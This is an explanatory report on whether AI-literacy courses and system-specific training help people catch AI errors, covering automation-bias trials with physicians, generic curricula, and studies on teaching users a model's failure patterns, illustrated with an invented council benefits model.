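The physicians may have been sensibly deferring to the classification rather than showing bias. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the classification was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference, but reply that the physicians should at least have based their ratings of the drug on the recoveries they had seen. That seems right for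 the useless drug, where even the lower rating was far from zero. But for the effective drug, the average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients was almost exactly correct.

In the first experiment, neither a positive attitude to AI in general nor a belief that this AI was reliable made a detectable difference to how strongly the labels influenced the physicians' treatment decisions. These attitudes were self-reported by about a hundred people, but the results give little support to the idea that more scepticism would have been enough. The experiments tested medical qualification alone, whereas some other trials have recruited physicians with training in AI.

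Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked whether people can tell how accurate an algorithm is. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, made predictions about defendants and loan applicants with the help of an algorithm's risk scores. The researchers varied how the scores were presented and how participants used them. In every condition, participants failed to judge how accurate the algorithm's predictions and their own were, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

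A reanalysis of the older meta-analysis gives more reason for hope. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded what chance each of the 74 papers had given its participants to learn. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

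People working with AI did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone when they received feedback (g = 0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17). Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is tentative. The gap was clearer when the AI also explained its outputs (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help people mainly when they can find out whether the explanation led them to the right answer. But no study gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways.

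Berger and colleagues also had case-by-case data from three studies, in which participants learned to side with a more accurate AI over time only if the task gave them informative signals. This may help to explain why the physicians learned so little from 60 prompt and accurate outcomes. The only information they had about each patient was the AI's label, so nothing showed them on which patients the label might be wrong. They could have discovered that the labels were worthless only by keeping count of how often the labels matched the outcomes.

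Operators of an in-house system would usually have more information than that, but worse feedback. A caseworker can open documents and sees far more than 60 claims, but the result of an investigation arrives weeks later and may go to someone else. The council could improve her feedback by sending her the outcomes of her own decisions, including those for a random sample of unmarked claims that someone has checked in full.

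### Is missing knowledge the cause?

People in these experiments oversaw AI poorly, and most of them knew little about the system they were overseeing. Most of the experiments cannot show whether a briefing on the AI's failures would have improved oversight, because they gave all participants the same information about those failures, or none. Lack of skill at the task, a lack of feedback, and payment that rewarded agreement with the AI could each explain some of the results.

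In some cases, the system had no pattern of errors to teach. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw suggestions from a simulated product with no real history of failure, so a trainer could have told them at most how often the suggestions would be wrong.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students judged whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease. One group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. The paper concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to take on the AI's bias. Because the groups received different information, the experiment provides some evidence about cause, but only for telling people an error rate, not for describing a failure pattern.

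Laboratory conditions also differ from those at work, which could make oversight look worse or better than it is. Many participants were students or online workers with no stake in the outcome, and few sessions lasted long enough for anyone to get to know a system. By contrast, child-welfare staff who screen calls using a risk score may use the same tool for years. They can also draw on information the tool lacks, which the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues could not do.

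Error rates probably matter most. In Dratsch's study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with 8% of outputs from the council's model. Rarer errors do less damage if an operator accepts everything, but they also give her fewer chances to notice a pattern. A radiologist who missed most of the errors when 30% of cases had them would be unlikely to catch a larger share at 8%.

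## What do generic AI awareness courses teach, and what do they change?

The easiest way to prepare operators is to send them on a general AI course, and many of these are free. Elements of AI, which began in Finland in 2018, has had more than two million enrolments, according to the think tank Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The UK government offers short courses that earn a digital badge, and plans with its industry partners to train 10 million workers by 2030. EU law requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy, so an employer may well arrange a course before anyone asks what the operators of a particular system need to know.

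### What the curricula contain

The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* in February 2026 as voluntary guidance for the agencies, colleges and employers that design training. It sets out five content areas:

- **AI principles:** AI finds statistical patterns in data, may give different outputs for the same input, and can be confidently wrong.
- **Uses of AI:** these include drafting text, answering questions and transcribing speech, as well as producing recommendations or risk assessments to support a decision.
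- **Directing AI:** workers learn to write clear prompts, supply context and refine the answer.
- **Evaluating outputs:** workers check facts against trusted sources, look for gaps and faulty logic, and apply their own expertise.
- **Responsible use:** workers keep confidential information out of AI tools, follow workplace policies, report problems and remain accountable for what they produce.

The department put most emphasis on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), because that is what many people now mean by "AI". It did not claim that the five areas are enough for every job. Employers may need to define the skills that each role requires, and the department encourages them to build training around their own tools and tasks, though a course that followed this advice closely would no longer be generic.

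Interface divides workplace training into three tiers, each building on the one below. The first is for everyone in the organisation and covers what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, the main risks (including fabricated outputs, bias and exposure of personal data) and where to take a concern. The second is for people whose jobs require them to use an AI system, and adds the system's limits and failure modes and how to verify its outputs. The third is for people who operate or oversee systems that EU law classes as high-risk. They learn to recognise malfunctions, drift and bias in their particular system, and when and how to override it.

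### The syllabus at the benefits office

The council's caseworker could learn everything in the five content areas and in Interface's lowest tier and still lack most of what she needs to oversee the benefit-claims model. The table uses the invented example, in which self-employed people with irregular income account for half of the model's errors.

| Topic | What a generic course teaches | What the caseworker needs to know |
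|---|---|---|
| Errors | AI can be wrong, so check its outputs against trusted sources. | The model does badly when pay fluctuates. Payslips or invoices will often settle the matter. |
| Bias | AI reflects human choices about data, and can treat some groups unfairly. | Honest agency workers get wrong marks because their income entries resemble false entries in old claims. |
| Confidence | An output can sound certain and still be wrong. | Every mark looks the same. The model is right on 92% of all claims, but on only 60% of those from self-employed people with irregular income. |
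| Escalation | Report problems and remain accountable. | Confirming a mark stops the rent money. An override corrects one claim, while a suspected pattern has to go to the data team. |

Everything in the middle column is correct, but it doesn't help the caseworker decide which file to open first. "Trusted sources" is also vague until someone tells her which document settles which kind of doubt. A tenancy agreement, for example, can confirm a claimant's rent but not their income last month.

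The row on bias probably matters most. The department's five content areas cover the human decisions behind an AI system but do not list bias as a topic, while Interface's lowest tier does. A caseworker who has taken a course on bias will probably think first of sex, race and nationality, since those are the usual examples. She may check whether the model flags too many foreign names and find nothing, because the model's problem is with how people are paid. That problem could still harm one nationality more than others if many of its members are agency workers, but she would find the connection sooner by starting from the payslips.

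Some general statements about AI are also false of this model. A course on chatbots rightly teaches that the same question can produce different answers. The council's model, like most systems that sort cases by fixed rules learned from data, always gives the same output for the same entries. A caseworker who ran a doubtful claim through it again and got the same mark might wrongly take the repetition as confirmation. Training in prompt writing does not help her either, because she does not write prompts for this system. The model's errors also look different from a chatbot's, because it wrongly marks a claim rather than inventing a quotation.

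### What general knowledge is good for

Generic content supplies some things that system-specific training might omit or would have to teach first, such as vocabulary. If the data team tells a caseworker that the training data contained few agency workers, the warning will mean little unless she knows that a model learns from past cases. She also needs some of this vocabulary to report faults in a form the data team can use. A complaint that the system is unfair to cleaners may be a good observation, but an analyst can do more with a note that the model seems to flag claims with weekly changes in income.

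Courses can also give people a reason to check. Someone who expects a computer to be always right, like a calculator, has no reason to open the payslips after the model has marked a claim. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (Pinski, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, argues that people expect AI to behave as consistently as ordinary software. It can be sensible to stop using an ordinary program as soon as it makes a mistake, because it will make the same mistake again. Pinski cites experiments in which people lost trust in an AI after seeing it make one mistake. Learning that a useful system will sometimes be wrong may therefore prevent excessive distrust as well as excessive trust.

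Pinski's further point that AI can learn and improve, sometimes by making mistakes, also needs a local correction. The council's model learns from a caseworker's overrides only if the data team collects them and retrains it. A caseworker who assumes that the model is learning from her may correct the same error for months without reporting it.

The rules on data and use are perhaps the most clearly worthwhile part of a generic course. The caseworker probably has access to AI tools other than the benefits model, and a course on that model alone might not mention them. She should know not to paste a tenant's bank statement into a public chatbot for a summary, and that she remains responsible for a decision letter that a chatbot drafted. These rules are much the same across the council, so it makes sense to teach them to all staff at once.

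None of this establishes that a generic course makes people better at catching errors. For that, the most informative recent trials come from medicine.

### Physicians after a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants were physicians who had already completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

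Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

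| Measure | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the harm from wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, and all the cases were about equally hard, the second group would have scored about 62% on the three cases with wrong recommendations, compared with about 85% for the other group. The same calculation for first-choice diagnoses gives about 62%, compared with 90.5%. By this rough estimate, the physicians still reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases where ChatGPT was wrong. But some of them may never have seen the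 errors, because only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors. The loss was probably larger among those who consulted it.

The trial shows that people remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because both groups had received it. Untrained physicians might have scored 45% on the three altered cases, which would make the course look very useful, or the same 62%. To find out, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to take the course or not, and give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. They would also need to report results for right and wrong recommendations separately, to show whether the course had merely made physicians less willing to follow any advice from ChatGPT.

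*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another, earlier trial in Pakistan that also provides no estimate of the benefit of training, because all the participants were trained. Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers trained 60 physicians in AI and then gave only some of them access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The abstract presents this result as support for AI education, but the trial shows only that access to the model had a large benefit.

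### Is more scepticism the right aim?

The trial with deliberate errors does not establish that the physicians gave ChatGPT more weight than it deserved because it was a machine, so it does not show that courses should make people more suspicious of AI. Physicians who receive a false laboratory result will probably also diagnose worse, and that is not automation bias. To test whether the source mattered, the trial would have needed another group who received the same false recommendations under, say, a colleague's name.

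The distinction matters less to a hospital deciding whether a literacy course is a sufficient safeguard, because a misdiagnosis is just as harmful to the patient if the physician would have believed the same advice from a colleague. But it affects what the hospital should teach. A course might try to weaken a special deference to machines if that is the problem, but if physicians were simply misled by plausible, false information, they need some way to tell which information is false.

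In the earlier trial, the language model on its own scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. The physicians must have missed useful advice, whether because they did not ask for it, did not believe it or did not use it in their answers, so more suspicion of the model would hardly have helped them.

Comparing the two trials supports the same conclusion. Trained physicians without a language model scored 42.6% in the first trial, while those who received three corrupted recommendations out of six scored 73.3% in the second. The participants differed, and the cases may have too, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. Still, it seems quite possible that the physicians in the second trial would have done worse by ignoring ChatGPT than they did by consulting a sabotaged version.

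The right balance between trust and suspicion may be different at the benefits office, where caseworkers may make fewer errors than the model. A course provider who has seen neither the model's error rate nor the caseworkers' cannot know whether to encourage more suspicion or less.

### A traffic light on the screen

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up trial in which the researchers tried to show physicians when to be suspicious. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. All the physicians assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

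One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also received two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), meant to give physicians a realistic expectation of the model. The second was a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged the assessments of three language models from different families to get this rating. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

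Because the same physicians received both cues, the trial cannot show how much either one contributed. There is some reason to credit the traffic light, since its rating changes from case to case and can indicate which three recommendations are wrong, whereas the benchmark figure is the same for every case. But the benchmark figure may have changed how readily physicians accepted ChatGPT's advice in general, or how seriously they took the traffic light. Two further groups, each given only one of the cues, would have made it possible to separate their effects.

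The high share of errors also complicates the result. When half of the recommendations are wrong, a physician can do better simply by doubting all of them more, because many of those doubts will be justified. At the council, where 8% of outputs are wrong, the same general suspicion would mostly fall on correct outputs. Taken alone, the benchmark figure could have encouraged too much trust, because it described ChatGPT's normal performance and these recommendations were deliberately far worse.

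Whichever cue produced the effect, the physicians were using an on-screen aid. All of them had already taken AI training, and the trial tested the effect of adding information to the screen. It did not test whether they could find errors once the traffic light was removed. A course has to teach something that learners can remember and use later, whereas the traffic light has to be shown for every case.

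For an operator, an aid may well be the better choice. The caseworker does not have to remember a colour code from a training day six months ago, and the data team can update the signal when it retrains the model. But the council could not simply copy the physicians' version, which relies on three general-purpose language models. These can assess a written medical case because their training data included a great deal of medicine. It included nothing comparable about this council's claims, and if the models were given only the form entries, irregular income might lead them to the same errors as the council's model. The data team could instead base the signal on the validation files and show amber for every type of claim on which the council's model often fails.

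She would still need to learn what amber means. If she took it to mean "probably fraudulent" rather than "the model is unreliable here", the signal would leave the people it was meant to protect worse off. Such an aid therefore reduces the need for system-specific training but does not remove it. She would also have a second system to oversee, because the aid can show green when the model is unreliable.

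### Experiments with untrained comparison groups

Unlike the physician trials, a few experiments can measure what general knowledge about AI adds, because they compared people who received it with people who did not. Chiang and Yin tested short literacy interventions in 2022. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a paper on how overestimating one's own ability affects the use of AI, cites their work when it lists AI literacy among the factors that shape trust in AI and reliance on it. General lessons can evidently change behaviour, but that doesn't show whether they improve people's sensitivity (how well they tell correct AI output from incorrect) or only move their criterion (how readily they accept it).

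*AI Knowledge* (Pinski, Adam and Benlian, 2023) reports an experiment with 111 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed enough attention checks. Of these, 56 read a short explanation of what people and AI each do well and badly when they classify images. They read, for example, that AI is good at images with distinctive patterns, and that people are better when an image calls for social understanding. They then summarised the main points in two sentences. The other 55 received no explanation.

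Everyone then tried to classify eight difficult photographs, such as pictures of similar dog breeds, by choosing from five options. For each photograph, participants could let their own answer count or hand the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. The AI was a Google image classifier that is right 78.1% of the time on the collection the photographs came from. Participants who had read the explanation handed over 62.3% of the decisions, compared with 48.2% in the other group. Pinski and colleagues report that handing over more decisions improved performance.

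Handing more decisions to the AI would be expected to raise scores, because the researchers had deliberately picked photographs that people find hard, and participants' own answers were right only 28% of the time. If the classifier did as well on these eight photographs as on the whole collection, handing over every decision would give a score of 78%, handing over 48% at random would give about 52%, and handing over 62% at random would give about 59%. A person could therefore gain seven points by going from 48% to 62%, without any idea which photographs the AI was likely to get wrong.

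The paper makes the stronger claim that AI knowledge brought people's decisions into line with their own judgement of who was better suited to the task, but the evidence is thin. Participants rated how well each photograph suited a person and how well it suited an AI, but the researchers averaged these ratings over all eight photographs before relating them to the number of decisions handed over. The analysis therefore cannot show whether participants handed over the photographs they had rated as better suited to an AI.

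The figures in Pinski's dissertation, which reprints the study, also fit the claim poorly. The coefficient linking the AI ratings to handing over decisions was 0.101 among participants who read the explanation and 0.085 among those who did not, with standard errors above 0.05 in both groups. The study reports that the two coefficients differ significantly, but with standard errors that large, a gap of 0.016 is not significant by the usual test for independent groups.

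The experiment shows that a few minutes of fairly general teaching can correct a reluctance to use AI on tasks where AI is much better. This is useful because many people underuse good advice. But participants never saw an output that they could accept or reject, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers. The same lesson could do harm at the benefits office if it encouraged a caseworker to defer to the model on claims that she can assess better than the model can.

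Even the effect of knowledge on enthusiasm for AI seems to vary. Pinski and colleagues expected their explanation to make people more inclined to keep using AI, but found that it could make them less inclined, even though the same people had just handed over more decisions to it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 101 adults without AI expertise used one of two versions of AiLingo, a learning app about AI. Those who used the full version gained more AI literacy than those whose version lacked its special design features, and this gain was associated with a more positive attitude to AI and a stronger intention to keep using it. Neither experiment measured whether people became better at noticing wrong outputs.

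More recent work has mostly measured learning. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study of interactive tutorials with 605 participants, who could experiment with an AI system and observe it instead of only reading about it. They measured how well participants learned concepts such as fairness, bias in language models and whether a dataset represents the people it is supposed to describe. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked with a chatbot. According to the paper, there is still little empirical work on automation bias at that stage of medical training.

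Understanding a concept is a reasonable goal for a course, and may be a step towards better oversight. But a caseworker who can explain unrepresentative data well could still confirm the system's next wrong mark, because nobody has told her which claimants the council's data represent badly.

The tools for measuring AI literacy make this gap easy to miss. In the questionnaire in Pinski's dissertation, people rate their own knowledge of topics such as the types of technology behind AI, and their experience of using it. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that the validated literacy scales were built for students and the general public, and that researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity. Interface recommends against certificates in AI literacy until better measures exist, because they could encourage box-ticking and untested courses. For its own lowest tier, it proposes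 as evidence a record that the training or an equivalent measure took place. An employer could have this record for every caseworker without knowing whether any of them would open the payslips.

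## Does teaching a model's failure patterns help people oversee it?

A caseworker who knows that the council's model does badly with fluctuating pay should be better at choosing which claims to check than one who knows only that AI makes mistakes. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether people can learn such patterns and use them. They often call this teaching "onboarding" because it comes before people start to use a particular model. Lessons improved accuracy in one controlled experiment but made little or no difference in others, and some learners applied a pattern to cases it did not fit.

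### From a list of errors to a lesson

The procedure that Stringham and colleagues analyse begins with a model's test results and ends with a test of the learners. At the council it would go roughly like this:

1. The data team runs the model on claims with known answers and separates the wrong outputs from the right ones. It uses claims that were not in the training data, because a model usually does better on cases it has already seen.
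2. An analyst or a program sorts the wrong outputs into groups of similar claims, and counts how many right outputs fall into each group.
3. Someone describes each group in words, such as "self-employed claimants whose income varies from month to month".
4. The team turns the description into guidance: "Do not rely on the model for these claims. Open the invoices."
5. Caseworkers learn the guidance, practise on sample claims with feedback, and take a test.

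*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) suggests three standards for guidance on a model's failures. It should tell people whether to override the model and what to do instead. It should be simple enough to remember, because extra detail about a model can make people worse at spotting its errors. And it should cover only failures that are common or serious, because people start to ignore warnings they see all the time.

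A team that knows a failure pattern could repair the model instead of teaching people to work around it, but Cabrera and colleagues argue that repairs are often slow and uncertain. In earlier interviews, developers described fixing one problem and then seeing the model fail elsewhere. The data needed for a repair may also be expensive or hard to find. The council, for example, would need many more investigated claims from self-employed people. Until it has them, teaching the failure pattern is a reasonable stopgap.

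### Can people work out a pattern from examples?

Some of the early work taught people the task more than the model's weaknesses. In 2020, Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan built tutorials for people identifying fake hotel reviews, using software to help choose the examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag objected that this selection method ignored what the learner could already do, and that showing people examples was not enough. They wanted each example to teach when to rely on the AI.

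Their method rests on a mathematical model of the learner. A person applies the lesson of an example to every sufficiently similar case, and otherwise sticks to old habits. The software picks examples one at a time, always adding the one that would prevent the most errors. If learners never stretch a lesson to cases where it is wrong, this procedure comes with a guarantee:

loss with the chosen examples ≤ (1 − 1/e) × loss with the best examples + (1/e) × loss without teaching

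The chosen examples reduce loss, the total penalty for errors, by at least about 63% as much as the best possible set would. A simulated learner that followed these assumptions went from 91.0% to 96.3% correct on an image task after four examples.

Real people learned much less. The researchers recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, participants could answer themselves or let an AI answer. The researchers had sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as musicians, films and soccer, and simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

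One group of 50 people worked through nine teaching examples. After each example, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the words most typical of the topic. They then wrote themselves a rule, which they could reread during the test. Another 50 people had no teaching, but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

The taught group scored 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. The taught group did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they passed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the taught group, because the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers.

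The rules participants wrote help explain the result. Only 25 of the 50 correctly identified the AI's strong and weak topics. Another 14 wrote rules that were about the wrong feature of the questions, too narrow, or too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. The broad rules break the assumption that the mathematical guarantee depends on.

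Participants who wrote correct rules scored 62.8, about nine points more than the rest. The rules may not have caused the difference, since careful people would probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. Even participants who wrote correct rules often failed to follow them.

Half of the participants therefore missed the pattern, even though it had no exceptions and they had received feedback on examples selected by software to reveal it. A caseworker who learns from the claims that reach her has a harder job, because the council's model is still right on 60% of the claims in its weakest group. It seems safer to tell her the pattern in words.

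### Can people use a pattern that someone else describes?

Cabrera and colleagues tested written descriptions of an AI's weaknesses with 225 Mechanical Turk workers on three tasks, which involved bird photographs, fake hotel reviews and labelling satellite images. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the first two tasks in their meta-analysis. For each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 with an AI alone, and 25 with an AI and the descriptions. The researchers made up the AI's outputs so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another.

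The descriptions appeared on the screen whenever a case belonged to a weak group, so participants did not have to remember a pattern or recognise it themselves. In this respect, the descriptions are more like the physicians' traffic light than like a course.

People with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the hotel reviews (95% interval for the gain 6 to 22 points) and the birds (0 to 16 points). The difference was not significant on the satellite images, where people were right about 90% of the time without help. But people with descriptions did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without descriptions in any of the three tasks, so the overall gains could have come from the AI.

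The descriptions did help with one group of photographs, which showed two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's wrong suggestions did worse on these than people without AI, but those who also saw the descriptions did not. They could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look carefully.

The hotel review results are more puzzling. The AI was weak on very short reviews and on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, but describing these weaknesses to participants made no significant difference to their accuracy on either group. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override an output even when they knew it was probably wrong. Yet every review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who knew that the AI was right on one in five reviews of a certain kind could have scored 80% on them by always giving the opposite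 answer, even if they could not judge the reviews themselves.

Few people seem to have worked this out, which is a good reason for guidance to spell out the action. Reversing the output works only when a system with two possible outputs is wrong more than half the time. That is not true for the council's self-employed group, so the guidance for that group has to direct caseworkers to check the invoices.

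### Traffic lights and exam questions

The most careful test of onboarding is by Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software, IntegrAI, searches for groups of cases on which people's habits cost them accuracy. It needs records of how people do the task alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. For each possible group it calculates, in simplified form:

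gain = errors people make by habit − errors they would make by following the rule

The rule is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. Suppose caseworkers accept the model's output on all 100 claims from self-employed people with irregular income, and make 40 errors. If they would make only five by ignoring the model and deciding from the invoices, the gain is 35 fewer errors. If they already decide these claims from the invoices, the gain is zero and the lesson would waste their time, however often the model fails. Coverage and error ratio describe only the model, so they would be the same in both cases.

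In the first of two studies, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from a real image-recognition model that also drew a box around any light it detected. IntegrAI found ten groups of photographs to teach. For each group, participants judged an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read a description of the group with a recommendation. They later repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

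The second study used GPT-3.5-turbo and questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. In both studies, some participants saw on-screen recommendations during the test, either with or without lessons beforehand.

| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
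| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For the traffic lights, people who had the AI and the lessons scored 5.4 points higher on accuracy than people who had the AI but no lessons. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation and is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.042). The taught group also worked faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. They did better than the AI alone, which people in experiments on AI assistance often fail to do.

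Everyone, including the group without lessons, had read a card that gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photograph. The study therefore measured what lessons add to written facts about the same system, which is a more demanding test than comparing lessons with no information.

Some of those facts were hard to use, though. According to the card, the AI was right on only 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights, but participants could not tell whether a photograph belonged to that group without already knowing the answer. At best, they could have inferred that the AI tended to miss lights, and so doubted its answer more when it reported none.

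It is less certain that the descriptions produced the benefit. Other participants practised on examples from groups that a rival program had found, and learned whether they and the AI were right, but received no descriptions or recommendations. They scored 80.4%, which Mozannar and colleagues point out was not significantly better than no lessons. They conclude that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the gap between the two kinds of lesson is only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance, and practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

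It is also uncertain whether the taught group caught more of the AI's errors. They pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% in the group without lessons. Some of the improvement may have come from accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected, and an overall accuracy figure cannot separate this from catching more errors.

For the exam questions, the lessons had no detectable effect. The difference was −0.6 points, but with groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four. A lack of failure patterns cannot fully explain this result, because the researchers deliberately included five subjects on which GPT-3.5 did much better than average and five on which it did much worse.

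Mozannar and colleagues offer two other reasons. People working alone were about 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, so they had little to contribute when they overrode it. GPT-3.5 also sometimes expressed uncertainty in its explanations, which warned untaught participants on the questions where they needed a warning.

### Can software find the right patterns?

Stringham and colleagues investigated why the exam lessons failed. They suspected that the software had described GPT-3.5's weaknesses badly, in which case even an attentive learner would have learned the wrong thing.

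The researchers tested whether four automatic methods could find failure patterns that were already known. Each exam question belongs to a subject, and each problem in their school mathematics set belongs to a skill, so sorting a model's errors by these labels showed which subjects and skills it handled badly. They then removed the labels, gave the errors to the four methods and compared the resulting descriptions with the known patterns. A language model rated each match from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings were very close to a person's.

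The simplest method usually did best. It showed GPT-4o all of a model's errors and asked what they had in common. Its descriptions received average ratings of 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. IntegrAI, which first converts each case into a list of numbers and searches for clusters, averaged 2.4 to 3.25. The researchers considered a description rated 4 usually good enough to teach, but said one rated 3 often omits something important and may mislead.

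One known weakness was multiplying and dividing fractions. A good description of it mentioned multiplication or division with a mix of fractions and whole numbers. A bad one referred to complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", so someone who learned it would check the wrong problems.

Mozannar and colleagues, who developed IntegrAI, had already tested it by creating artificial weaknesses in three datasets and measuring how well it recovered them. It scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It usually did better than rival programs, but the groups it found matched the true ones too loosely to be a good basis for a training course.

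The software's method for improving a description is still worth copying. It shows a language model examples from inside and outside a group, asks for a description of the group, and then looks for cases that the description gets wrong. For example, it first described a group of photographs of empty highways at night as highways at night in various kinds of weather, because the captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. After the software added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description mentioned the lack of traffic. An analyst at the council could do much the same by hand, by taking a few claims that fit her description but that the model handled correctly and asking how they differ from the failures.

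An in-house team may not need automatic methods to find failure patterns, because it can sort errors by the fields on its own forms, as Stringham and colleagues sorted them by subject and skill. Automatic methods become useful when the records lack the relevant feature.

A system's users can also supply that feature. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, asked people to write a sentence on why they thought a model had gone wrong, and built a tool that groups similar reports for developers. A single report is weak evidence, but 30 caseworkers' notes about agency payslips would give the data team a group to test. But people can report only the errors they notice, so the method would reveal little about unmarked claims.

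### Predicting a failure and getting the right answer

Stringham and colleagues' second explanation for the failed exam lessons was that the study had measured the wrong thing. A person may learn exactly where a model fails and still not answer more questions correctly, because she does not know the answers either.

Suppose that on some group of cases the AI is right with probability a, and a person working alone is right with probability h. If she stops relying on the AI for the whole group, her accuracy on it changes by h − a. On an exam subject where GPT-3.5 is right 55% of the time and she is right 50% of the time, a correct warning about the AI's errors would lower her accuracy by five percentage points if it led her to stop relying on the AI. She would do better to keep using its answers while distrusting them. Final accuracy would then show no benefit from the teaching, even though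 she had learned the lesson.

They therefore repeated the exam study with a different measure. Twenty participants looked at 20 questions and recorded for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, without having to answer the questions themselves. They then learned GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses from the descriptions IntegrAI had generated for the original study, and went through the 20 questions again.

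After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants were better at anticipating when GPT-3.5 would fail (p = 0.0009, Cohen's d = 0.88). This effect size seems to measure the average gain relative to how much gains varied between people, so it is not comparable with the figures from the meta-analyses. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points among people with a graduate-level background in computer science and by 20 among the others. But one participant was still right only 25% of the time.

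The results also varied greatly by subject:

| Exam subject | Right before lessons | Right after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

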